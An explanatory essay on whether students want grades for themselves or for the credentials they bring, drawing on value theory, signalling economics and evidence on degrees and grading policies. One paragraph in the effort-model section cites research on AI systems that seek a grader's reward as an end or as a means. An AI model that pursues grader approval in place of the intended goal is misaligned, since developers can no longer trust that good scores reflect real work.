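# Do students value grades for themselves or for the credentials they bring?

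## What does it mean to want a grade for itself?

A grade is a letter, number or class of honours that a teacher or examiner gives to record how well a student did in a piece of work or a course. Schools and universities list a student's grades in a transcript, the official record of courses and results. In the United States, they usually also combine the grades into a grade point average (GPA) on a scale that runs up to 4. A credential is a document or status that others use to judge a person, such as a transcript, degree, certificate or offer of admission.

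American schools did not always give grades, and those that adopted them had several purposes in mind. The University of Michigan's CRLT, in *The Purpose(s) of Grades*, names three: certifying that students have mastered a subject, motivating them to learn it, and ranking them. Eubanks, in a presentation on assessment data, lists many other uses. Grades help decide whether a student may stay enrolled, take the next course, enter a particular major, keep financial aid or transfer credits, and some employers screen job applications by GPA. According to NEPC (2021), an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, if a single teacher stopped grading, most families would be horrified, and the school would have trouble computing a GPA or choosing a valedictorian, the top student of the graduating class.

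So much depends on grades that students' hard work for them needs no other explanation. But some observers have suspected that students come to care about grades beyond their usefulness. A review in the magazine *Scholastic Teacher*, reprinted in a book on grading by Kirschenbaum, Napier and Simon (1971), complained that American schools had turned grades from a means into what people commonly regard as the goal of education.

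The sociologist Howard Becker, who published a study of University of Kansas students with his colleagues in 1968, had a plainer account. *Making the Grade Revisited* describes grades as "the currency of campus life". The faculty decided what students had to take, how to assess it and what followed from the assessment. Students had no say in any of this and organised their efforts around the one thing that counted, their grades. They worried about failing, professional school and employers. But Becker also tells of a new professor who gave everyone in a seminar 3.5, hoping to get grades out of the way. Two students from another department came to him, quite distraught, because their department expected a 3.7. They may have needed it for a fellowship, minded how they stood among their classmates, or simply wanted the 3.7, and we can't tell which from the story.

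### Ends and means

Something has terminal value for a person if they value it as an end, apart from what it leads to, and instrumental value if they value it because of what it leads to. Money is the usual example of an instrumental good, so Becker's word "currency" implies that students want grades for what they lead to.

One way to find out which kind of value a thing has is to keep asking why it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it brings them pleasure, and eventually the answers reach something that "just is" good. The entry is about what is good, not what students treat as good, but the same method works for both. A student who wants an A in organic chemistry may explain that medical schools look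 at the grade and that she wants to be a doctor. For her, the A is a means to something else. If she could give no further reason for wanting the A, and this wasn't because she had failed to reflect, the A would have terminal value for her.

Hailey McAfee, a student at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, gave a clear example of instrumental value. Wellesley keeps first-semester grades off the transcript, and McAfee told The Wellesley News that she took calculus that semester because she feared a poor grade would otherwise lower her GPA. She wanted to protect her average and was content to risk a bad grade that would not count toward it.

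Terminal value is harder to illustrate from life, so this example is invented. A retired accountant takes an evening course in Latin. He will never apply for anything again, nobody will ask how he did, he has no doubts about his abilities, and he would learn as much Latin with a B as with an A. He wants the A anyway and gives up weekends for it. An observer would have to rule out a similar number of other motives before concluding that anyone wants a grade for itself.

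To want a grade for itself is to value it for its own sake, wherever its value comes from. Some writers equate valuing something this way with intrinsic value, and EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this conflates two contrasts. The contrast between ends and means, as Langton (2007) sets out Korsgaard's view, concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether the value comes from the thing itself or from an outside source. A grade gets whatever value it has from the institution that awards it and the standard behind it, but students might still want it for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* argues that an object can have value for its own sake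 because of its relations to other things. An A from a notoriously severe examiner might be an example.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and asking whether it would still be good. This test fails if applied literally to a grade, because an A with no course, examiner or other students is just a letter. A workable version keeps the course and the examiner and removes only what the grade leads to. Schools and colleges sometimes do roughly this for other reasons, and how students then behave is better evidence than anything they might imagine about themselves.

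Psychologists use similar terms for a different contrast. A person has intrinsic motivation when the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation when they do it for a separate outcome. In this sense the retired accountant has extrinsic motivation, because the A is separate from the Latin, even though the A is his final aim. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, add that people can internalise extrinsic motives and come to act on them willingly. A finding that grades weaken or strengthen intrinsic motivation is therefore about interest in the work, and doesn't show whether the student wants the grade as an end.

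### What a grade-chaser may be after

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), an earlier article from the same school of psychology, mentions a student who learns a set of skills because they will yield "a good grade and the privileges a good grade affords". The grade and its privileges arrive together in that phrase, as they usually do in life. Two further things tend to come with them, and a student who works hard for an A may want any of the four:

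- the credential, with the places, jobs and money that it helps to secure;
- the grade itself;
- what the grade shows about the student, either to the student (that she is able) or to other people (whose approval she wants);
- the learning, including any pleasure in the work.

Questionnaires cover some of these better than others. *Academic Motivation Scale (AMS)* contains the 20-item school version by Alivernini and Lucidi (2008), in which students rate possible answers to the question "Why do you go to school?" from 0 to 7. Some answers concern the credential, such as a better salary or a more prestigious job later on. Others concern showing that one is intelligent or can succeed in one's studies, or feeling important when one does. Others concern the pleasure of learning new things. No item mentions getting good grades. A student who wanted good grades for themselves could express this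 only through answers about salary or pride, and the researchers would score her as motivated by those.

Asking students directly whether they want good grades does not help much either. *Clarifying achievement goals and their impact* (2003) reports five studies, one of which followed students through a difficult course for future medical students. The researchers separated the goal of learning from the goal of demonstrating ability, and both from the goal of getting a good grade. Wanting a good grade was equally related to the other two goals, which is what one would expect if students with quite different aims can all say "I want an A." However, the studies measured how goals are related and what they predict, so they do not rule out that some students want only the grade.

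### A model of effort

A little algebra shows what kind of evidence could separate these motives. Suppose that a student chooses an amount of effort, *e*, and that *e* units of effort earn a grade of *e*. Effort costs the student *e*²/2 in tiredness and lost time. With this formula each further unit costs more than the one before, and the cost of a little more effort, at any level, is *e* itself. Against the cost stand three benefits. Each unit is worth *c* for the credential, *t* for the grade itself, and *l* for the learning or the enjoyment of the task. The student's net benefit is

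(*c* + *t* + *l*)*e* − *e*²/2.

An extra unit of effort brings in *c* + *t* + *l* and costs *e*, so it pays to go on until the two are equal. The student therefore chooses

*e* = *c* + *t* + *l*.

Suppose a student puts in 5 units of effort for the credential (*c*), 2 for the grade itself (*t*) and 1 for the learning (*l*), for a total of 8 in an ordinary course. If a college then makes her an offer that only disastrous grades could affect, the credential no longer depends on her work, so *c* drops out and her effort falls to 3. If the school also stops grading her, *t* drops out and she puts in 1 unit, for the learning alone.

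Her teacher can infer almost nothing about her reasons from her effort of 8 in the ordinary course, because classmates with different reasons also put in 8. One, with *c* = 7, *t* = 0 and *l* = 1, cares nothing for grades as such. Another, with *c* = 0, *t* = 7 and *l* = 1, cares almost only about the grade. Their efforts differ only when the credential is safe. She then puts in 3, the classmate who wants the credential puts in 1, and the one who wants the grade still puts in 8.

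Researchers who train AI systems by reward, a score that an automated grader gives to each output, ask a similar question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper also distinguishes a system that treats the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues approval to protect some other objective. The second system has no reason to keep satisfying graders that can no longer affect that objective.

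The model makes assumptions that may not hold for real students. For example, it assumes that effort is equally burdensome before and after the college offer, but a student who already has a place may also find more appealing ways to spend her evenings. If effort became twice as burdensome for her, she would put in 1.5 units instead of the 3 the model predicts, and an observer would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the credential no longer motivating her.

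The model also assumes that the three benefits do not affect one another. In August 2026 the University of Michigan decided to drop grades for the first semester. A press report carried by *To improve student mental health, University of Michigan decides to deep-six grades* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a 20-year-old student named Louth, who had earned all As and one B in his first semester. He doubted that he would have worked as hard in pass/fail classes, but thought that he would have learned more without the pressure. The blogger reasonably asks how Louth could know that. But if Louth is right, *l* is not fixed. Suppose that it rises from 1 to 2 when grading stops. The first student's effort then falls from 3 to 2 instead of to 1, and a researcher who assumed *l* was constant would estimate *t* at 1, half its true value.

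### Where the motives come apart

Two facts about a piece of work matter most here: whether the student gets a grade for it, and whether the result has consequences for her. Together they make four situations. The table shows the effort that the model gives for the student with *c* = 5, *t* = 2 and *l* = 1.

| | The result has consequences | The result has no consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **The student gets a grade** | A course that counts towards college or a job: *c* + *t* + *l* = 8 | A course after a college place is safe, or a grade that stays off the transcript: *t* + *l* = 3 |
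| **The student gets no grade** | An unmarked portfolio that an admissions officer will look at: *c* + *l* = 6 | A test such as PISA: *l* = 1 |

In the top row, the grade stays but the consequences are removed, so the fall of 5 is the value of the credential. In the right-hand column, there are no consequences in either case and only the grade is removed, so the fall of 2 is the value of the grade itself. The left-hand column should show the same fall of 2, from 8 to 6. A different result would suggest that the motives interfere with one another.

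Going from the top left to the bottom right changes both the grade and the consequences. PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, gives students no grade and has no consequences for them. If a student's effort falls from 8 in class to 1 on such a test, we can conclude only that *c* and *t* add up to 7. Both the credential-seeker and the grade-lover would show this fall, so low effort on such a test cannot support the claim that students care only about credentials.

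The informative case is the top right, a grade without consequences, and Wellesley's policy comes close to it. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) describes how the college made all first-semester courses pass/fail from the autumn of 2014, while instructors kept recording letter grades. Students call these "shadow grades". According to The Wellesley News, only the student can view the letter, the official transcript does not show it, and the college does not release it to outsiders. If a student under this policy works harder for an A than she would out of interest in the subject alone, she is working for something other than the transcript.

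Even here the separation is imperfect, because students may use the protected semester to take different courses, as McAfee did. Butcher and colleagues found a shift towards science and mathematics courses with lower grades. Comparing grades before and after the change then partly means comparing different courses.

### Why leftover effort is not proof

Suppose a student puts 3 units of effort into work for a grade that has no consequences, and 1 of those units is for the learning. In the model, the other 2 units count as the value of "the grade itself", but they measure only the extra effort the student makes when there is a grade. Several motives besides valuing the grade for itself would produce that extra effort.

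The most obvious reason to care about a grade apart from the credential is self-worth. Some students feel like better or worse people depending on how they do at school, so even a grade that nobody else will see matters to them. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a hypothetical girl who studies very hard for a biology exam because she feels she has to prove herself, be a model student and live up to her family's standards. She doesn't mention colleges or employers, but the grade is still a means for her, because she wants it in order to meet those standards. Laboratory psychologists ran into the same difficulty when they treated persistence at a task, after any outside reason for it had gone, as a sign of intrinsic motivation. People whose pride was at stake sometimes persisted too, without reporting the interest or enjoyment that should accompany intrinsic motivation.

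The girl's mention of her family suggests another possible motive, which is approval. Parents ask about grades, and friends compare them. A student may work for a shadow grade, which employers don't see, simply because she will tell her mother about it. If students work for approval, their effort should fall when nobody else can learn the grade, but it need not fall if they work for self-worth.

Students can keep working for grades out of habit, without any present motive. A first-year student has typically spent a decade in classes where grades counted, and may keep revising before every test for a while after they stop counting, much as people keep getting up early in the first weeks of retirement. Effort that comes from habit alone should fade as the student gets used to the change, so a single semester is a short time from which to draw conclusions about lasting values.

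A grade also gives a student information she can use even if no one else sees it. If she is wondering whether to major in chemistry, she can learn something from a C, but only if she made a proper attempt. A grade can also have outside consequences even when the rules suggest it has none. A professor who remembers an excellent exam may later write a letter of recommendation, and a student who does not fully trust the college to keep a grade private will work as if it might get out. In both cases some of *c* remains, and the observer counts it as *t*.

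Self-worth is the hardest of these to separate from terminal value, because a grade is so close to what it shows about a student. Suppose the registrar mistakenly records an A for a paper that earned a C, and only the student ever finds out. If she wanted evidence of her ability, the A is worthless to her, but if she just wanted the A, she has it. Yet she could also want, as an end, to have *earned* an A, and then the false one wouldn't satisfy her either. *A Distinction in Value* allows for this kind of want, since an earned A has value for its own sake through its relation to the work behind it. From the outside, she would look just like a student who needs the grade to think well of herself.

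## What is a grade worth as a signal to colleges and employers?

Economists have used wages to estimate what credentials are worth, which is roughly the *c* of the model above. Researchers have no such price for how much a student values a grade for itself, and can only infer it. Economists have also argued for half a century about why credentials raise wages. A student with purely practical aims has a reason to learn if employers pay for what she knows, and good grades are then a by-product. But if employers pay for what her record leads them to believe about her, she has a reason to want the record even where she learns nothing by getting it.

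### Spence's model of signalling

When a firm hires someone, it usually doesn't know how productive they will be, and it may take months to find out. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can see some facts that applicants can't control, such as age or sex, and others that applicants can change at a cost, such as education. Spence called only the second kind "signals" and asked when an employer could rely on them.

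His example has two kinds of worker. The less able produce 1 for the firm and the more able produce 2. Schooling doesn't change what either kind produces. An amount *y* of schooling costs a less able worker *y* and a more able one *y*/2, counting strain and time as well as fees. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, *r*, produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly.

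Under this pay scheme, each worker chooses either no schooling or exactly *r*, because stopping short of *r* or going beyond it adds cost without raising pay. The table shows a worker's pay minus the cost of schooling when *r* is 1.5.

| | No schooling | Schooling of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able worker** | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| **Abler worker** | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

The less able worker does better without schooling and the abler worker does better with it. The same holds for any requirement *r* between 1 and 2. The less able skip schooling as long as 1 is more than 2 − *r*, so *r* must be above 1. The abler get schooling as long as 2 − *r*/2 is more than 1, so *r* must be below 2. The employer later sees that workers with schooling produce 2 and those without it produce 1, which confirms the employer's belief even though nobody learned anything useful at school.

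Schooling can signal ability only if it costs abler people less. If it cost both groups *y*, the requirement would have to be above 1 to keep the less able out and below 1 to bring the abler in, which is impossible.

Signalling can also waste a lot of effort. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 cuts what an abler worker keeps from 1.45 to 1.05, but doesn't help the employer tell the two kinds of worker apart any better. If the workforce were split evenly between the two kinds and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and all of them would be better off than under any of these requirements. Abler workers gain from signalling only when they are scarce enough. If they make up a fifth of the workforce, the average wage is 1.2, so they do better with a requirement of 1.5, which leaves them 1.25.

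Spence also found that a schooling requirement can persist even when employers learn nothing from it. Suppose again that half of the workers are more able and half less able, and that the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with schooling of at least 0.4 and 1 to anyone with less. Both kinds then get the schooling, since even the less able keep 1.1 with it and only 1 without it, so the employer can't tell them apart. Something similar may explain why a 3.5 upset the two students in Becker's seminar. If nearly everyone in their department got a 3.7, students didn't stand out by getting one, but they looked worse than the rest if they got less.

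The main rival to signalling is the human capital account, which economists associate with Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer. It holds that schooling makes people more productive, so employers pay them more. Spence assumed in his example that schooling did not raise productivity, to make the logic of signalling clear, but he allowed that real education might. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart using ordinary data, because under both, abler people get more schooling and earn more. The accounts differ on what should happen when a student gets a credential without any extra learning, or learns less and gets the same credential.

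### Extra pay for finishing a degree

Economists looked first at people who leave just before the end. If schooling pays because of what it teaches, a student who drops out a year before graduating should lose about a year's worth of extra pay. If employers treat the degree as a signal, she should lose much more. The extra pay for finishing, beyond the pay for the years themselves, has the name "sheepskin effect", since universities once wrote their diplomas on sheepskin. To estimate it, economists fit an equation to survey data:

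log wage = *a* + *b* × years of schooling + *d* × degree + terms for experience and other characteristics.

Here "degree" is 1 for people who have a degree and 0 for everyone else. If *d* is 0.1, people with a degree earn roughly 10% more than people with the same number of years in school but no degree. *d* would be close to 0 if pay depended only on the skills gained in each year of study, and *b* would be close to 0 if it depended only on diplomas.

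The results have depended heavily on how well researchers could observe degrees. *Sheepskin Effects and the Returns to Education* (Ferrer and Riddell, 2001) reviews the American studies. In one of the earlier ones, Hungerford and Solon (1987) used a 1978 survey of white men and had to assume that everyone with twelve years of schooling had finished high school and everyone with sixteen had finished college. They found about 9% more pay for a bachelor's degree and nothing extra for finishing high school.

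Jaeger and Page (1996) checked the assumption in *Degrees Matter*. In 1992 the survey switched from asking people about their years of schooling to asking about their credentials, and Jaeger and Page matched people who had answered both versions. The economist Bryan Caplan, who defends signalling partly by pointing to how students behave, quotes their figures in a blog post, *BAAAA! Tremble Before the Mighty Sheepskin Effect*. Only 84% of people with exactly twelve years of schooling had a high school diploma, and 87% of those with sixteen years had a bachelor's degree. Earlier researchers had therefore counted many dropouts as graduates. According to Ferrer and Riddell, correcting this raised the estimated sheepskin effect for white men from 12% to 28% for a bachelor's degree, and from almost nothing to about 13% for high school.

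Other data show similar results for college and weaker ones for high school. Ferrer and Riddell used the 1996 Canadian census, which recorded both years of education and credentials, and found that a high school diploma added about 4% to men's earnings and 6% to women's, while a bachelor's degree added more than 20%. They estimated that credentials account for about 30% of the total return to sixteen years of education. *Labor Market Returns to Two- and Four-Year Colleges*, by Kane and Rouse, used American college transcripts and found that students earned roughly 5% more for every year of credits they completed, at both two-year and four-year colleges. Most of the degrees in their data added little beyond the credits, but a bachelor's degree added 24% for men.

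Some of *d* may reflect things other than the value of the signal. People who finish a degree are probably more persistent, on average, than people who leave in the final year. An employer may notice this persistence at work and pay for it without asking about the diploma. Ferrer and Riddell also suggest that completing a whole programme may give students a "package" of behavioural, intellectual and social experiences that those who leave early miss. In that case, some of the jump in pay at graduation would be a return to human capital.

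### A diploma without extra learning

To get around this problem, a researcher needs people who differ only in whether they have a diploma. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, found them among students who had to pass a standardised exit exam to graduate. Students who pass or fail by one mark know about the same amount and have spent about as long in school. If those who passed go on to earn more, the difference must come from the diploma, which is "essentially a piece of paper" and cannot make anyone better at a job.

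Clark and Martorell found little evidence that the diploma raised earnings. In a working paper with the same title, Martorell and Clark (2010) used data from Florida and Texas to rule out an 8% increase in earnings in each state, and any increase above 5 or 6% when the two states were combined. An increase of 4% is still possible, and would add up to a lot of money over a working life.

This conflicts with the 13% from Jaeger and Page's data, and the exit-exam result deserves more weight as a measure of the signal. The 13% estimate compared graduates with everyone who had spent as many years in school but lacked a diploma, adjusting only for the few characteristics in the survey. The reasons people lacked a diploma may also matter to employers. The exit-exam comparison is also well suited to detecting signalling. If employers relied on the diploma and knew little else, they would treat a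 student who had barely passed as a typical graduate, and she would gain a great deal from a lucky mark.

The diploma may matter so little because employers of high school graduates don't check it, or because they learn enough from interviews, references and previous jobs. The finding doesn't necessarily apply to university degrees, which have larger sheepskin effects and are often required for jobs. It also doesn't prove the human capital account, since the diploma could be worthless even if school taught nothing, as long as employers judged ability by other means.

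### The same degree with less learning

A reform in Colombia came close to the opposite experiment. In 2006 the Universidad de los Andes, the country's top university, shortened its degrees in economics and business from four and a half years to four. Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, used the change to study how pay changes when students learn less but the degree keeps its name. Coursework fell by 20% in economics and 14% in business. The economics degree had twelve fewer courses, and six compulsory subjects, including monetary policy and public finance, became optional.

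In an earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Human Capital on Earnings* (2016), Arteaga shows that the size of Los Andes's entering class, its exam scores and the dropout rate did not change noticeably with the reform. A shorter degree would normally attract weaker applicants, which would give employers reason to think less of its graduates, but Los Andes had a fixed number of places and filled them solely by scores on the national school-leaving exam. If employers had been paying only for the ability it takes to get in and graduate, pay should have stayed the same.

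To account for general changes in graduate pay, Arteaga compared the change in Los Andes graduates' wages with the change at other leading Colombian universities over the same period. Relative to the others, wages fell by about 16% in economics and 13% in business. In the earlier version, law graduates of Los Andes, whose curriculum stayed the same, saw no such fall. Students who had enrolled before the reform and finished under the new rules earned about 16% less in economics and 10.5% less in business, and they could not have chosen the university for its shorter degree. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Arteaga built a comparison group from the majors and universities that best matched earlier wages at Los Andes, the estimates ranged from 7 to 13% in economics and from 5 to 20% in business.

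Most of the lost pay seems to have come from graduates getting worse jobs. The share of economics graduates working at the hundred highest-paying firms fell from 24% to 14%. Colombia's central bank gives candidates a written exam or asks for a presentation before it interviews them. It hired 27% of the Los Andes applicants for its economist posts who had taken the old curriculum, and 6% of those who had taken the new one. After allowing for the change among applicants from other universities, the fall was about 17 percentage points. Several employers told Arteaga that their tests detected the difference, and that some of the optional material was vital for the work.

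These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that a degree pays only as a signal, and Arteaga rejects that view but allows for some signalling. Lost skill may not explain the whole fall in wages, though. Most of the employers in the study knew about the reform from recent graduates, so they may have rated applicants lower even when those applicants knew as much as their predecessors. Employers also said that professors of elective courses often help students with job offers and referrals, and students who take fewer electives meet fewer professors.

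The fall is also surprisingly large. A fifth of a four-and-a-half-year degree is a little under a year of coursework, and by Kane and Rouse's estimate, the loss for a year of credits would be roughly 5%. The comparison is loose because it spans different countries, decades and kinds of college. Perhaps the courses Los Andes dropped were unusually useful, or perhaps a small difference in preparation decides who gets the best jobs when many good candidates compete for them.

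The evidence from Florida, Texas and Colombia fits a mix of the two accounts better than either alone. A high school diploma adds little for borderline students, and learning at university matters a good deal for pay. But college degrees still show large sheepskin effects, and none of these studies tests what a bachelor's degree would add for students who narrowly missed one. In Colombia, graduates of more reputable colleges start on higher pay than others with the same admission scores. Their pay also grows faster, which a signal of admission scores alone would not explain.

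### From degrees to grades

Grades can work as signals in the same way as schooling. Spence measured education by a single number for convenience, but noted that education could include the institution, grades and recommendations as well as years. His model also requires a signal to be easier for abler people to acquire. This seems plausible for grades, because an able student usually needs fewer hours of work to get an A than a weaker one.

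Grades may also distinguish between people with the same degree. Spence pointed out that signalling breaks down if education comes only in large lumps. In his example, workers can get 1 or 3 units of schooling but nothing in between. One unit doesn't separate them, because the less able lose nothing by getting it too, and the higher wage doesn't justify 3 units even for the abler workers. Grades supply the steps in between, so an employer with two hundred applicants who all have the same degree can sort them by GPA, as some employers do.

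If an employer interviews every applicant with at least a 3.5 average and no one else, a student who cares only about getting an interview benefits from raising her average from 3.4 to 3.5 but not from raising it further. In practice, she applies to several employers and perhaps to graduate schools, often without knowing their cutoffs, so any improvement might help. This uncertainty alone can give her a reason to keep working after her grades are good enough for any particular job.

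A small difference in marks can have its largest consequences in college admission. Los Andes admitted students by exam score alone, and in Arteaga's sample its graduates earned 45% more on average than graduates of the next ten universities in the national rankings. Los Andes students also had higher scores and richer parents than the others, so attending would probably not raise a marginal student's earnings by the full 45%. But she gets whatever part of the gap does come from attending only if she scores above the cutoff.

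Finland's school-leaving exam allows a cleaner measure of what a grade does. Examiners turn marks into grades at fixed cutoffs, so students with almost identical marks can get different grades. Those just above a cutoff go on to better-quality education than those just below it, though not to more years of it. They are no more likely to have a job later, but they earn more. The difference peaks at age 48, at between 1 and 5% of yearly earnings. This is much less than the return to a bachelor's degree, but it comes from a one-step difference in grade on one exam.

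The Finnish effect is largest near age fifty, which is odd if a grade works only as a label. Once people are in a job, their employers can see how well they work and have less need of their school records. Arteaga cites two studies of this process, by Farber and Gibbons (1996) and by Altonji and Pierret (2001), as a reason to expect signals to matter most in the first years of a career. On that reasoning, the effect should fade by the time people are thirty. The likely explanation is that the grade got the student into a better course or college, and the advantages of that better start then accumulated. Similarly, research on people who graduate in recessions, which Arteaga also cites, suggests that graduates' first jobs affect how well they do for years afterwards.

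Better education accounts for at most 60% of the Finnish gain in earnings, so at least 40% comes about in some other way. Employers may have looked at the exam grades. A higher grade may also have made students more confident, leading them to apply for better opportunities. If so, part of the grade's apparent effect on wages would come from that added confidence.

Students' skills earn a separate reward. Among college graduates in Colombia, those who score one standard deviation higher on a measured skill, such as numeracy or a foreign language, earn 1 to 3% more. (Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Graduates of academic programmes and of reputable colleges also earn more than those from public vocational programmes. The link between skills and earnings is a correlation, unlike the Finnish result, but it fits what the Colombian employers said about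 their tests. A good transcript helps an applicant less where the employer can assess her directly, and probably helps her most when there are too many applicants to assess.

### Why pay does not reveal motive

Grades help students get into better colleges, and the resulting advantage can last for decades. This doesn't mean that students want grades for that reason. Spence remarked that people who acquire a signal need not think of themselves as signalling. He also noted that education might bring enjoyment or status, and proposed adding these benefits to the wages offered. Someone who wanted a grade for itself would fit into his model in the same way. A small change to his example shows that this motive could go completely unnoticed.

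If *y* is a level of grades, which the two kinds of worker reach at the same costs as before, and everyone values each unit of it at 1/4 for its own sake, then the net cost of a unit is 3/4 for a less able worker and 1/4 for an abler one. With a requirement of 1.5, the less able worker would get 2 − 1.125 = 0.875 by meeting it, so she still prefers the 1 she gets without it. The abler worker gets 2 − 0.375 = 1.625 and still meets it. Everyone has the same grades and pay as in a population that doesn't value grades for themselves, so an economist with perfect records of both could not tell the two populations apart. The requirements that would separate the workers do change, from a range of 1 to 2 to a range of 4/3 to 4, but an employer who uses a single cutoff never reveals that range.

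Wage data are an imperfect guide even to the practical motive, because a student's effort depends on what she expects a grade to bring her, and her expectations may be far from the estimates. Few seventeen-year-olds know what a higher grade will add to their earnings at 48. One may believe that a single B will ruin her chances of a career, and work much harder than the true return would justify. Another, whose parents talk constantly about college, may never have thought about wages. An outsider who knew only the true return might conclude that the first student loves grades for themselves, when she has overestimated their practical value. To separate the two motives, researchers need cases in which students know that a grade will bring no practical benefit, as at business schools where MBA students keep their grades from employers.

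## Do students choose courses and effort the way credential-seekers would?

The way students go about their work might show why they want grades, which pay records can't. Caplan uses such behaviour as evidence in his book *The Case Against Education*, which attributes most of the extra pay that education brings to signalling. In *The Magic of Education*, his notes for a course on the book, he claims that signalling accounts for at least half of this extra pay and gives 80% as his best estimate. If he is right about how students behave, they care more about their records than about learning. They might want a good record for the places and jobs it brings, or for the grades themselves.

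### Cancelled classes and easy As

Caplan points to behaviour that would make little sense if employers paid only for skills. Colleges almost never check who attends lectures, so anybody could move near Princeton and learn there for free, but hardly anybody does. Students seek out professors who grade easily over those who teach the most useful skills. Some cheat, although cheating teaches them nothing. In Econlib's *With apologies to Jeff Foxworthy…* (2012), Caplan adds that students worry about failing the final exam but not about forgetting the material afterwards. In *Bryan Caplan’s The Case Against Education*, a review of the book, Collins says his own undergraduates fit this description. They want a good grade, and most won't do anything that doesn't lead to one.

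In Bet On It's *A Puzzle for Human Capital Extremists Revisited*, Caplan points out that students cheer when a teacher cancels class, even though they have paid to be taught and get no refund. A building contractor, by contrast, wouldn't cheer if his roofers skimped on the shingles to go drinking. Caplan concludes that students want "not knowledge, but certification". When the teacher covers less, they can get the same grade and diploma by learning less.

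Students may welcome a cancelled class because they are short-sighted and prefer a free morning to a benefit years away. Caplan answers that short-sighted students wouldn't wait for the teacher to cancel, because they could simply stop attending, though he admits that this works better for college students than for schoolchildren, who have to attend by law. But students could have enough self-control to attend and still be relieved when class is cancelled. Someone who struggles to get to the gym twice a week may also be relieved to find it closed, even though he goes for his health and gets no certificate.

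An experiment in an introductory economics course suggests that some students are short-sighted even about grades. Some students earned credit for problem sets, while others got the same problem sets without credit. First-year students who earned credit scored a third to two-thirds of a letter grade higher on the exams. Practice would have helped the others on the exams too, but apparently many needed a more immediate reward. A far-sighted student would have practised without credit, whether she wanted credentials, grades or knowledge.

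A student who values learning may also cheer when a class is cancelled. Suppose she values what she would learn in a lecture at $20 and would pay $30 to avoid the time and boredom of attending. If she alone misses it, she also loses marks that she values at $15. She attends, because the learning and the marks together are worth $35 to her. If the teacher cancels the lecture for everyone and drops the topic from the exam, she loses $20 of learning, avoids $30 of trouble and keeps her marks, so she is $10 better off. Her cheering shows that the learning alone wasn't worth the trouble to her, but she may still value it a good deal. It also doesn't show why she values the marks.

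Students may pay for a certificate even when the learning itself is valuable. The Big Questions' *The Case Against The Case Against Education* (2018) compares a degree to advertising for a good product. Harvard students may learn a lot and pay for both the knowledge and the proof of it, since employers can't reward knowledge they don't know about.

Students who celebrate losing lessons may even be losing money, since pay fell after a university in Colombia cut its coursework. Caplan mentions the possibility that students cheer because they mistakenly believe in signalling, but dismisses it as contrived. That possibility is a serious objection to using students' behaviour as evidence of how employers set pay. It matters less as an objection to using that behaviour as evidence of students' motives, because a student who wrongly thinks that only her transcript counts is still working for the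 credential.

Caplan discusses grades and diplomas together, as things employers see. He doesn't ask whether students would want good grades if employers never saw them. The table shows how four imaginary students, each with a single motive, would respond to the situations he describes. Two of them want an A for itself, but only one of those two cares whether she earned it.

| | Wants to learn | Wants the credential | Wants any A | Wants an A she has earned |
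|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancelled class** | Sorry | Glad | Glad | Glad only if the A still feels earned |
| **Professor known for easy As** | Cares only how well he teaches | Takes the course | Takes the course | Avoids the course |
| **Safe chance to cheat** | Has no use for it | Cheats | Cheats | Refuses |
| **Free lectures, with no grade or record** | Attends | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away |
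| **Forgetting after the exam** | Minds | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind |
| **Easy major that employers look down on** | Cares only about the subject | Avoids it | Chooses it | Avoids it |

A student who wants the credential and one who wants any A for its own sake would differ only in whether they choose an easy major. Either may have scruples about cheating. Caplan's evidence therefore counts against the view that students mainly want to learn, but leaves open which of the other motives they have.

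Caplan says that employers know which majors are easy but not which professors are, so an A from a lenient professor looks as good to them as any other. Someone who wants to impress employers should therefore look for easy professors within a respected major, while someone who just wants As should be happy with an easy major too.

In 2004, Wellesley College told professors to keep average grades in most introductory and intermediate courses at or below 3.33, a B+. Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation* (2014) describes a study of the results by Butcher and colleagues. Students became less likely to take courses or major in the departments that had graded generously. Economics gained students at the expense of other social sciences. High grades had evidently drawn some students to those majors, even though a transcript clearly shows a student's major.

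That looks more like wanting As than wanting to impress employers, but there are other explanations. An employer can know an applicant's major without knowing how generously that department grades, and according to the same post, employers and graduate schools may not look into why an applicant's grades are low. In that case, an easy major helps with credentials. Students may also take a low grade as a sign that they aren't suited to a subject. Owen, who has studied how grades affect whether students stay in a field, suggests that more generous grading may keep more of them there.

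### Choosing courses by their median grades

In April 1996, Cornell University's Faculty Senate voted to publish the median grade in each course online and to print it on transcripts beside the student's own grade. This made it much easier for students to find easy As. The university committee behind the policy expected students to behave like credential-seekers. It thought they might take more courses with low medians if people reading their transcripts could see that a B− in a hard course was a good result.

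The university began posting the medians online in autumn 1997 but didn't add them to transcripts until 2008. For about a decade, students could easily look up which courses gave high grades, but prospective employers couldn't tell from a transcript. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009), in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, found that students shifted to leniently graded courses from ones they would have chosen if grades hadn't mattered.

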